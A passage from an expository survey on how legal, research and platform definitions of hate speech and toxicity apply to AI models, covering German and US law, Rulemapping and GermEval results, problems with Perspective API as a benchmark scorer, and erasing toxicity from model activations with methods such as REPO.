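| Speaker | What standing did the speaker have with the audience? | No |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite others? | Partly |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative was the speech? | Yes |
| Extent | How public was it, and how many people did it reach? | No |
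| Likelihood | How probable and how imminent was harm? | Only to a small extent |

The post scores high on content and form. If its author were an unknown person with twelve followers, most of the other factors would count against treating it as a crime. The assessment would change if the author led a militia and posted it during a week of riots.

### A definition without a ban

A New York law defines hateful conduct but doesn't prohibit it. The state legislature passed it after a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 and broadcast the attack online. Under the law, hateful conduct means using a social media network to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" a group because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. The post about ethnic Germans clearly qualifies, since vilifying a group because of its ethnicity is enough.

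The law requires social media networks to give users a way to report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they respond to such reports. A network that knowingly fails to comply faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a legal blog, sued together with the video platform Rumble and its subsidiary Locals, and the trial court blocked the law in 2023. On appeal, the federal Second Circuit court observed in *Volokh v. James* (2025) that the state's definition includes constitutionally protected speech. It concluded that the law would be constitutional unless it forced networks to adopt that definition, and asked New York's highest court whether it did.

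That court chose the narrower reading in June 2026, by four votes to three. *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct* (Mann and Polster, 2026) explains that a network can comply by providing a button for complaints of any kind and publishing a policy of never removing anything. The dissenting judges objected that this effectively took the concept of hateful conduct out of the Hateful Conduct Law. The court only interpreted the statute, though news coverage treated the ruling as a victory for the law. The constitutional question went back to the Second Circuit, which Mann and Polster expect to let the law take effect.

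Another New York law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, requires large platforms to publish their terms of service and report to the state on how they enforce them. In August 2026, a judge dismissed a challenge to such a disclosure law, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (2026).

As the Second Circuit describes the terms of the platforms in Volokh's lawsuit, Rumble prohibits grossly offensive content, including racism and hatred, and content that incites violence, but doesn't prohibit content merely because it may "vilify" or "humiliate". Its rules would therefore cover the post about ethnic Germans. Locals prohibits threats of violence against individuals or groups and otherwise leaves moderation to its users. If the post's author deleted the call for violence and kept the contempt, the post would still be hateful conduct in New York.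 Locals would probably leave it to users, and Rumble's decision would depend on whether a moderator considered it racism or only vilification.

A developer who used New York's definition of hateful conduct for a model could truthfully call it a legal definition, but an eraser built on it would remove a category of mostly lawful speech.

### Why the text is not enough

Erasure methods such as LEACE work on the activations a model computes from a text. Two identical posts produce identical activations even if only one is a crime, so no probe or direction can separate them, however good the labels are.

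It is still possible to fit a direction to legal labels, so it's worth working out what that direction would represent. Let $X$ be the activations for a post, and let $L$ be 1 if the post was an offence and 0 if it wasn't, as decided by a court that knew all the circumstances. A standard identity of probability theory gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, L) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(X,\ \mathbb{E}[L \mid X]\big).$$

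$\mathbb{E}[L \mid X]$ is the share of offences among posts with the same activations. The court's knowledge of the circumstances affects the direction only through this share. The share also depends on where the posts came from, since a collection drawn from criminal trials contains far more illegal uses of a given sentence than a random sample does.

The effect on erasure is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let $W$ be 1 if the wording attacks a protected group, and let $K$ be 1 if the circumstances are serious enough to make such an attack illegal. An offence requires both, so $L = WK$. If serious circumstances occur in a fraction $q$ of cases, whatever the wording, then

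$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, L) = q\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, W).$$

The two directions are parallel, and LEACE depends only on the direction. A researcher who sets out to erase illegal attacks will therefore make exactly the same edit as one who sets out to erase all attacks, even if only one attack in a hundred is illegal. In real data, the two directions would differ somewhat because wording and circumstances are related, but the difference would come only from clues in the wording. For example, a post that names a street and a time is more likely to lead to violence.

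A researcher could instead add a description of the speaker, the audience and the situation to the text before running it through the model. The activations could then reflect those facts, but most hate speech datasets don't record them. When a model writes new text, many of these facts don't exist yet. A chatbot might produce the sentence about ethnic Germans for a novelist, someone training moderators, or someone who plans to post it to a million followers. Whether the sentence was punishable under section 130 or *Brandenburg* would depend on how a person used it, and the model's activations can't determine that in advance.

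### Supplying the rule when the model is used

A developer can leave the concept in the model instead of removing it, and provide a definition whenever the model has to make a decision, a method called definition-conditioned classification. A model that retains information about what slurs mean can apply German law to one post and a platform's rules to the next. The method suits moderation better than text generation, because the model can still write hateful text. A company can screen a chatbot's answers with a classifier, but someone running a downloaded model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

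Rulemapping is a strict version of this approach. A legal expert draws the tree of elements and attaches short explanations, taken from court decisions and legal commentaries, to the question at the end of each branch. A language model answers each of these questions separately, yes or no, and an ordinary program combines the answers according to the formula. In von Cossel's study, a legal researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 built the tree in about three hours, then spent another four or five hours improving it on about 50 test cases.

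Von Cossel tested the method on 1,000 German posts. Two lay annotators had answered 15 questions about the legal elements of each post, and a fixed formula turned each annotator's answers into a verdict. The main comparison used the 868 posts on which the two verdicts matched. As a baseline, each model received the statute, the definitions and the logical relations in a single prompt, with instructions to reason through the elements in order.

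In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators judged punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the model flagged.

| Model | Rulemapping: precision | Rulemapping: recall | Single prompt: precision | Single prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
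| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Judging from the figures, about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. Mistral Large found about 71 of them with Rulemapping and wrongly flagged about 12 other posts. With the single prompt, it found about 55 and wrongly flagged about 57. The improvement is large, but the precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and recall of 0.82 to 0.89 in the paper's abstract cover only the best three models. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts.

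Any formula that requires several elements at once risks such failures, because a wrong "no" on any one element clears a punishable post. If a model correctly recognises each of three required elements 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will recognise all three only 73% of the time.

Von Cossel attributes the poor precision of single prompts to "scope drift", in which a model treats offensive speech as illegal. Most of the baselines flagged posts that denied the Holocaust, and sometimes posts that only mentioned denial. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but under a different subsection from the one the models were prompted to apply. The models seem to have relied on general knowledge of what is forbidden instead of the text of the rule.

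Rulemapping may perform less well in practice, for several reasons. The annotators' verdicts came from a formula that combined separate elements, much like the one Rulemapping uses, which may have given it an advantage over a model reasoning freely. Leaving out the posts on which the annotators disagreed also removed many hard cases. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best precision was 0.62, but this estimate is very rough because only nine of the posts were punishable. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a commercial version of the software.

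The models also received only the text of each post, so their answers about the public peace were partly guesses about the circumstances. The tree shows which question needs more information, though it doesn't solve this problem. Von Cossel's design allows some answers to come from records instead of a language model, so a platform could, for example, supply the number of people who saw a post.

### Defamation in GermEval 2026

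GermEval is a series of competitions for software that analyses German text. In one 2026 task, the software had to judge whether tweets met the legal standard for insult, defamation or intentional defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the source of the tweets as a right-wing extremist network. Annotators had labelled about 13% of the 3,263 training tweets as criminal.

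*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes the annotation scheme, which has up to six steps. Annotators first ask whether the target is a living person or a specific group distinguishable from the general public, then whether the statement is disparaging, and then whether it is a factual claim or an opinion. If it is an opinion, they weigh free expression against the target's honour by asking whether it is an insult intended only to defame, whether it contributes to a topic of public interest, and whether it goes beyond plausible criticism mainly to cause offence.

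The post about ethnic Germans would probably not meet the first requirement, because the majority of the population is hardly a specific group distinguishable from the general public. But Section 130 protects that majority as a section of the population. So even within one criminal code, the same people can be possible targets of one offence and not of another.

The scheme stops at the third step if a tweet makes a factual claim, because a court would have to hear evidence on whether the claim is true. A tweet accusing a politician of taking bribes may be a crime or accurate reporting, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

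Gnadt and colleagues tested how much legal detail a model needs. Given only the section numbers and titles, four openly available models had an average macro-F1 of 0.534. The average rose to 0.592 when the models answered the six questions in separate prompts. GPT-5.5 went from 0.440 with only the titles to 0.716 with separate questions, but the second score also reflects the use of labelled examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rule. With only the titles, GPT-5.5 did worse than a program that called every tweet lawful, which would score about 0.47.

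Even in their best configurations, the four open models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets, and most of the tweets they flagged were lawful. Gnadt and colleagues recommend such models for choosing what humans should review, but not for moderating alone. They also point out conflicting evidence from an earlier study of section 130 by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, in which models did better with abstract legal prompts than with detailed ones. Dividing a rule into separate questions seems to help in some setups, but adding legal text does not reliably improve a model's judgment.

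Classifiers trained on labelled tweets did better than models prompted with an explanation of the law. Steigerwald and colleagues won the defamation task with a macro-F1 of 0.83 on 577 new tweets, using the majority vote of nine trained classifiers. The best prompted system submitted by Gnadt and colleagues scored 0.72 on the same tweets. The labels evidently contain information that the written scheme lacks, which could be a better understanding of the law or merely the annotators' habits. The data may also be repetitive. In Gnadt and colleagues' tests, a program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet scored 0.644, higher than many of the prompted models. If the law changed, a trained classifier would need new labels, whereas a prompted model would need only the new text of the rule.

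### Fourteen elements of research definitions

Researchers' definitions of hate speech are usually simpler than legal ones. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research, platforms, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. Four of these form a basic definition: communication, hostile content, a target, and a link to a characteristic that the target group shares. Without that link, the definition describes offensive language. Four more elements add detail to the basic ones, for example by listing characteristics such as race and religion. The remaining six cover possible consequences for society, possible consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws.

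None of the 14 elements concerns the speaker's influence or the size of the audience. The elements about consequences describe what hate speech can lead to in general, such as division or violence, whereas *Brandenburg* and the Rabat Plan require an assessment of how likely a particular statement is to cause harm. Labels based on these research definitions are therefore a poor substitute for legal judgments, even when annotators follow the definition perfectly.

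Melis and colleagues then gave three small language models, now well out of date, different combinations of the elements and asked them to classify posts. The test data came from HateCheck (artificial test sentences), Learning from the Worst (posts that people wrote to fool classifiers) and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, first without a definition and then with whichever of 18 definitions worked best.

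| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 → 80.1 | 72.1 → 74.2 | 75.9 → 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 → 81.7 | 56.1 → 62.2 | 79.1 → 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 → 76.3 | 61.0 → 64.2 | 74.2 → 75.5 |

Definitions improved Flan-T5's results on all three datasets, but on two of them even the best definition made Llama's results worse. Since each second figure is the best of 18 attempts, part of the improvement is probably luck. Melis and colleagues suggest that HateCheck may have been in Llama's training data, which would explain why Llama did so well on it without a definition.

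Individual elements had more specific effects. Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even if offensive. Its error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, but its error rate on hateful sentences with disguised spelling rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The exception apparently made the model more accurate in the cases it described, but also more lenient in general.

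These scores can't show how faithfully the models followed a definition, because the labels stayed the same when the definition changed. If a definition excludes attacks on opinions but the annotators included them, a model that follows the definition will lose points. A better test would be to have experts label the same posts under several definitions and check whether the model's labels change on the same posts as the experts' labels.

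### Rules that change over time

Platforms also revise their definitions. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg compares 29 versions of the rules on hate at nine platforms from 2022 to 2026, counting only revisions that changed what a rule prohibits or allows. Nine of these are the platforms' first versions, which leaves 20 substantive changes in about four years. The rules of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social also include measures milder than deletion, such as a warning label or reduced reach, so a yes-or-no label for hate speech would not fully capture these rules.

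Visitors to Karg's site can submit a statement and see how an AI model called CoPE applies each version of a rule to it. The model only applies the written rules, so finding out what the platforms actually removed requires separate audits. CoPE also makes mistakes with short, broad rules. Snapchat prohibits content that demeans people because of their religion or immigration status. CoPE classified a statement criticising immigration policy as prohibited under several versions of this rule, with up to 79% confidence, although Karg had written it as an example of acceptable speech. When a verdict changes between two versions, the platform may have changed its policy, or the model may only have reacted to the new wording.

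Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made one of the best-known revisions in January 2025. It renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and, citing political and religious debate, began allowing users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts and data, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had announced plans to simplify the company's content policies and that Facebook and Instagram had joined other platforms in signing a new European code of conduct on illegal hate speech. Meta thus relaxed its own definition at about the same time as it made a new commitment on speech that European laws prohibit.

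A claim that gay people are mentally ill could count as hate speech under Meta's rules in December 2024 and be acceptable a month later. The post about ethnic Germans would very probably have broken both versions of the rules, because both prohibit dehumanising attacks based on ethnicity or national origin. If Meta had erased its earlier definition from a model, it would have had to relabel the affected examples and fit a new eraser to the unedited model. A system that receives the rule with each post needs only the new wording, and in a Rulemapping tree an expert might need to change only one branch. Someone would still have to check that the model follows the new rule, because the models that von Cossel tested kept flagging Holocaust denial under a subsection that doesn't cover it.

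## Perspective API as the measure of toxicity

Perspective API is a free web service that scores how toxic a text is. A program sends it a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. Researchers soon began using it to test language models, and a claim to have removed toxicity from a model often meant only that Perspective gave the model's output lower scores than before. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

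*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective API to a meeting between its developers and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and they built their definition of toxicity around that idea. They trained the main English model on comments, some from discussions between Wikipedia editors. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and the team merged their ratings into one label. News sites used the model's scores to sort comments for human moderators, or to warn people before they posted. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because the models would always make some mistakes.

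### The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to test language models in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective scores the continuations, and those above 0.5 count as toxic.

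The benchmark summarises the scores in two ways. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the toxicity probability was 0.88 on toxic prompts and 0.48 on harmless ones.

The figure of 0.48 looks alarming, but it depends heavily on the number of tries. If every continuation has the same independent chance $p$ of a toxic score, the chance of at least one in 25 is

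$$1-(1-p)^{25},$$

which reaches 0.48 when $p$ is only about 2.6%. The scorer's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If Perspective wrongly flagged 2% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 40%.

Three members of the team compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, the kind of text the benchmark uses it to score. The correlation between their judgments and the scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

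The test spread anyway, and *GLaM* (2021) reports a Google model's results on it, though Perspective was developed by another part of Google. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Their paper, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, is the fullest account of the tool's use in research.

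| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other detectors | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of the tool itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, Perspective produced or shaped the results. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned a single number for any sentence. Once the main benchmarks relied on it, anyone comparing a new model with older ones had to use it too. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still gave Perspective's established credibility in academic research as one reason for choosing it, and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) still used its scores to evaluate a detoxification method.

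### What the score measures

Construct validity is how well an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the 83 comparisons with other detectors provide little evidence of it. If a dataset's labels are for hate speech, agreement with them shows only how closely Perspective's toxicity scores match somebody's concept of hate speech. If the labels are for toxicity, they usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Agreement then shows that Perspective has learned the scheme, which could still be a poor measure of toxicity.

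Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against the assumption that toxic comments make people leave. In one experiment, removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on them. In an observational study, toxic conversations on Twitter attracted larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations did, so toxic content seems to engage some readers while repelling others.

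This is good evidence that abuse doesn't affect all readers the same way, but it doesn't show that abuse drives nobody away. People can spend longer reading a quarrel without joining it, and the person under attack may leave while the onlookers stay. Jigsaw relied on a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. More basically, the training labels are only crowd workers' guesses about how a comment would affect an unspecified reader, not records of whether anyone left.

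The workers also followed a different rule from the public one. Their instructions covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires both conditions, while the workers' rule required at least one. Friends who swear at each other over a football match may meet only the first condition, and a courteous expert who corrects a beginner's every sentence may meet only the second. Their comments would be toxic only under the workers' rule. If 20% of comments were rude, 10% were likely to drive someone away and 8% were both, the public definition would cover 8% of comments and the workers' rule 22%.

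The workers rated comments without the surrounding conversation, and the model scored them the same way. "Get out of here" may express delight at a friend's news or hostility to an immigrant, and Perspective gives it the same score in both cases. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse later in a long chatbot answer would not affect its score.

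In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi argue that no text is toxic by itself. They define toxicity as arising when an audience perceives a message as violating its norms and suffers stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese would count as low in toxicity if the recipient couldn't read Chinese. They would keep existing detectors as estimates of perceived norm violation, provided researchers state which audience and context they assume. Their definition is a reasonable account of what happens in a comment section, but it is hard to apply to a benchmark, which has no recipients whose stress could be measured.

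### Scores, thresholds and hate speech

Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised it on an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic. The two descriptions are compatible, since a score can be correct for that collection and wrong for others. If a share $b$ of the texts in a new collection is toxic, a score $s$ corresponds to a probability $p$ given by

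$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{b}{1-b},$$

provided that toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced collection. When 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 means a probability of about 11%, and a text needs a score above 0.95 before it is more likely toxic than not. Researchers have nevertheless used thresholds such as 0.5 or 0.7 on very different collections, often without reporting them.

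Even a correctly calibrated score would describe only an average reader. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. They conclude that a single classifier for everyone, such as Perspective, does not reflect these differences.

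Some researchers also used toxicity scores to measure hate speech. The more careful ones used the identity attack score and acknowledged that it was only a proxy. Others used the general toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of models, without mentioning that toxicity is a different concept. By the general score, a model that stops swearing but still politely calls an ethnic group inferior may seem to have lost most of its hate speech.

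Perspective can do badly even on concepts that seem close to toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold (1 would be perfect). They also cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### How a model became less toxic without changing

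Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, offered no way to call an earlier version, and said it couldn't notify users of every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. Its published scores dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored in the top quarter of the scale, about 5,000 still did.

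Many of the new scores were clearly better. The score for a sentence introducing an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts newly scored as toxic contained profanity inside longer or misspelled words, which the old version had missed. The problem was that researchers kept comparing the new version's scores with old ones.

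This happened in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that covered 37 models at the time. HELM scored each model's continuations when it added the model and kept the result. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same stored continuations to Perspective again. The share that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 places in the ranking changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0%, and from 35th place to 23rd. Its continuations were the same, but some of them now fell below the toxicity threshold under the new version of Perspective.

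The change in rank makes the effect look larger than it was. After the rescoring, the model in 17th place had a toxic share of 8.3% and the one in 34th place had 10.1%, so less than two percentage points separated models half the table apart. Even with 5,000 independent continuations per model, each share would have a standard error of about 0.4 points from chance alone, so much of the ranking was uncertain even before any retraining.

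Retraining does more damage to research on removal methods. A team that proposes a new method often scores its own results with the current version of Perspective and copies its rivals' scores from older papers. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of one method, UDDIA, only months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A difference that large between two methods could easily be mistaken for a real improvement. Researchers can't correct old results by subtracting a fixed amount, because rescoring also changed how the methods compared. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring, while DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic.

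Using old scores for the prompts causes another error. About half of the prompts labelled "toxic" no longer scored as toxic under the new version, so they were an easier test for a model than prompts that still did. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well as the continuations, the models' measured toxicity on toxic prompts went up. They advise researchers to rescore all the texts in a comparison together and to report the date.

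### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Researchers used Perspective's scores to label examples of toxicity, developers used them to decide what to drop from training data, and both used them to evaluate the resulting models. Because of this circularity, Perspective's mistakes don't show up in the evaluation, and scoring everything on the same day would not solve the problem.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a panel of people considers 100 of them toxic. Perspective flags 80 of those, along with 40 harmless ones, and the developer blocks every flagged answer.

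| | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 880 |
| Toxic according to the panel | 100 (10%) | 20 (2.3%) |
| Toxic according to Perspective | 120 (12%) | 0 (0%) |

The filter helps considerably, but it looks perfect when measured by Perspective's scores. Perspective misses the 20 toxic answers that remain and counts the loss of 40 harmless answers as part of the improvement. The test also can't detect whether those 40 come mostly from one group of speakers.

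The same applies to erasure. A researcher who fits an eraser to Perspective's labels and then grades the model with Perspective uses one definition consistently, but the grade can't show whether that definition is a good one. Some steering research relies on Detoxify, an open classifier, but grading with it instead gives only a partial check, because it was trained on labels from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective.

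Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that the loop amplifies errors, since a model inherits the filter's mistakes and then scores well because of them. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. To measure the amplification, one could train models on data filtered with and without Perspective and have people grade the outputs of both, without showing them Perspective's scores.

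### The case for Perspective

The alternatives to Perspective were often worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of a representative day on Twitter, which found that Perspective was very poor at detecting hate speech but still did better than the academic models. If researchers had rejected Perspective, they would have had to pay human annotators or use weaker classifiers.

Even an imperfect shared measure is useful for comparing two models, because mistakes that the tool makes on both partly cancel out. Hundreds of teams could make such comparisons for free. The comparison works less well when one of the models has undergone a removal method, because the method may change the kind of text the model writes. For example, the model may switch from slurs, which the tool detects well, to polite contempt, which it often misses.

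Jigsaw also disclosed more than its commercial rivals. It described its models, gave advice on thresholds, and published evidence that its own tool gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements of identity. It then ran a public competition to reduce the problem. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes Jigsaw's release of individual annotators' labels for a large collection of comments, which is the kind of data perspectivist research needs. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this openness is one reason so many of Perspective's failures are known, and that tools nobody can inspect may be no better.

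### The closure and the search for a successor

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore old and new texts together using Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. The release contains identifiers, scores and the time of each query, but not the texts. Researchers can use it as a fixed baseline for new classifiers, but not to score the output of a new model. It covers the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, so they can still find out which groups of annotators gave ratings closest to Perspective's scores.

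They also set out ten requirements for a successor.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version of the tool behind every result |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Input about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far annotators agree |
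| Multilinguality | Separate tests and published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software outside any one company's control, which never both labels training data and grades the resulting models |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and annotation schemes, with annotators' demographics |
| Legitimacy | A definition made with affected communities, and a record of their disagreements |
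| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Several funders, so that the loss of one doesn't end the service |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, take a written policy along with each text, so papers that supply different policies will not have comparable scores.

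*TriEval* (2026) replaces Perspective with a language model as judge, because Perspective could change between versions. This helps only if the judge is a fixed version that other researchers can run and its prompt is published. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared moderation models with general-purpose ones and found that both agreed poorly with human judgments. It concludes that an accessible policy may matter more than whether a company built the model for moderation.

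Some of the ten requirements conflict with others or with what made Perspective popular. Judging a comment in context requires personal data about speakers and targets, and publishing annotators' demographics may expose the annotators. A tool that preserves disagreement between communities might give a model several toxicity scores instead of one, so there would no longer be a single ranking of models. Researchers who still wanted a single ranking would have to say whose scores they used.

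A company can also hand over a tool instead of closing it. In 2022 Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta, moved to the non-profit MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines. Researchers could then score old and new texts with the same version for as long as they liked, and use the guidelines to study what Perspective's labels meant.

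## Erasing toxicity from a model's activations

Researchers have also used the labelled comments from Jigsaw's public competitions to look for toxicity inside language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear probe to classify the comments from activations in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

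### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues then searched the model's weights for whatever pushed activations in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 units that add to the activation $h$. Unit $i$ has two fixed vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and together the units add

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(h\cdot k_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero unless its input is positive. A unit switches on when the activation resembles its key, and its value vector then makes some words more likely.

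Some of the value vectors closest to the probe's direction promoted profanity, while others promoted words such as "hypocritical", "shameful" and "unacceptable", which a newspaper might use to describe a corrupt official.

Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer lowered the model's average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Preference training with DPO lowered it further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the weights. The weights before and after training had cosines above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The toxic value vectors were still there, but many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they switched the toxic units on less. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these units easier to switch on, the score went back up to 0.458.

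### How REPO works

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method meant to remove what preference training leaves behind. REPO uses 24,576 pairs of texts that Lee and colleagues created for DPO. Each pair consists of a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence.

An anchoring loss protects the model's behaviour on the non-toxic text. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's prediction of the next token and $\pi_\theta$ the edited model's. The loss is

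$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{t}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta}^{t}\big)\right],$$

averaged over the $T$ tokens of each non-toxic text. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they move apart.

A second, much smaller network, the discriminator, reads the last-layer activation of each token and estimates the probability that it comes from a toxic text. Its loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$, is low when its estimates are good. If it can do no better than a coin toss, its average loss per token is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. (The opening Wikipedia sentence gives it no clues, because the model computes the same activations for that sentence in both texts.)

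The language model and the discriminator then train against each other. Training normally computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. REPO reverses the sign of this gradient where it passes from the discriminator into the language model. In the same training step, the discriminator gets better at recognising toxic text and the language model changes its activations to make them harder to recognise. The combined objective is

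$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}},\qquad \min_{\theta_d}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights, $\theta_d$ for the discriminator's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between preserving and erasing.

Without the anchoring loss, the model could fool the discriminator by giving every token the same activation, which would make the model useless. The anchoring loss keeps the non-toxic activations roughly where they were, so the toxic ones have to move toward them. This shift should change what the model writes, because its next-token prediction depends only on the last-layer activation. If a toxic passage produces the same activation as a harmless one, the model continues both the same way.

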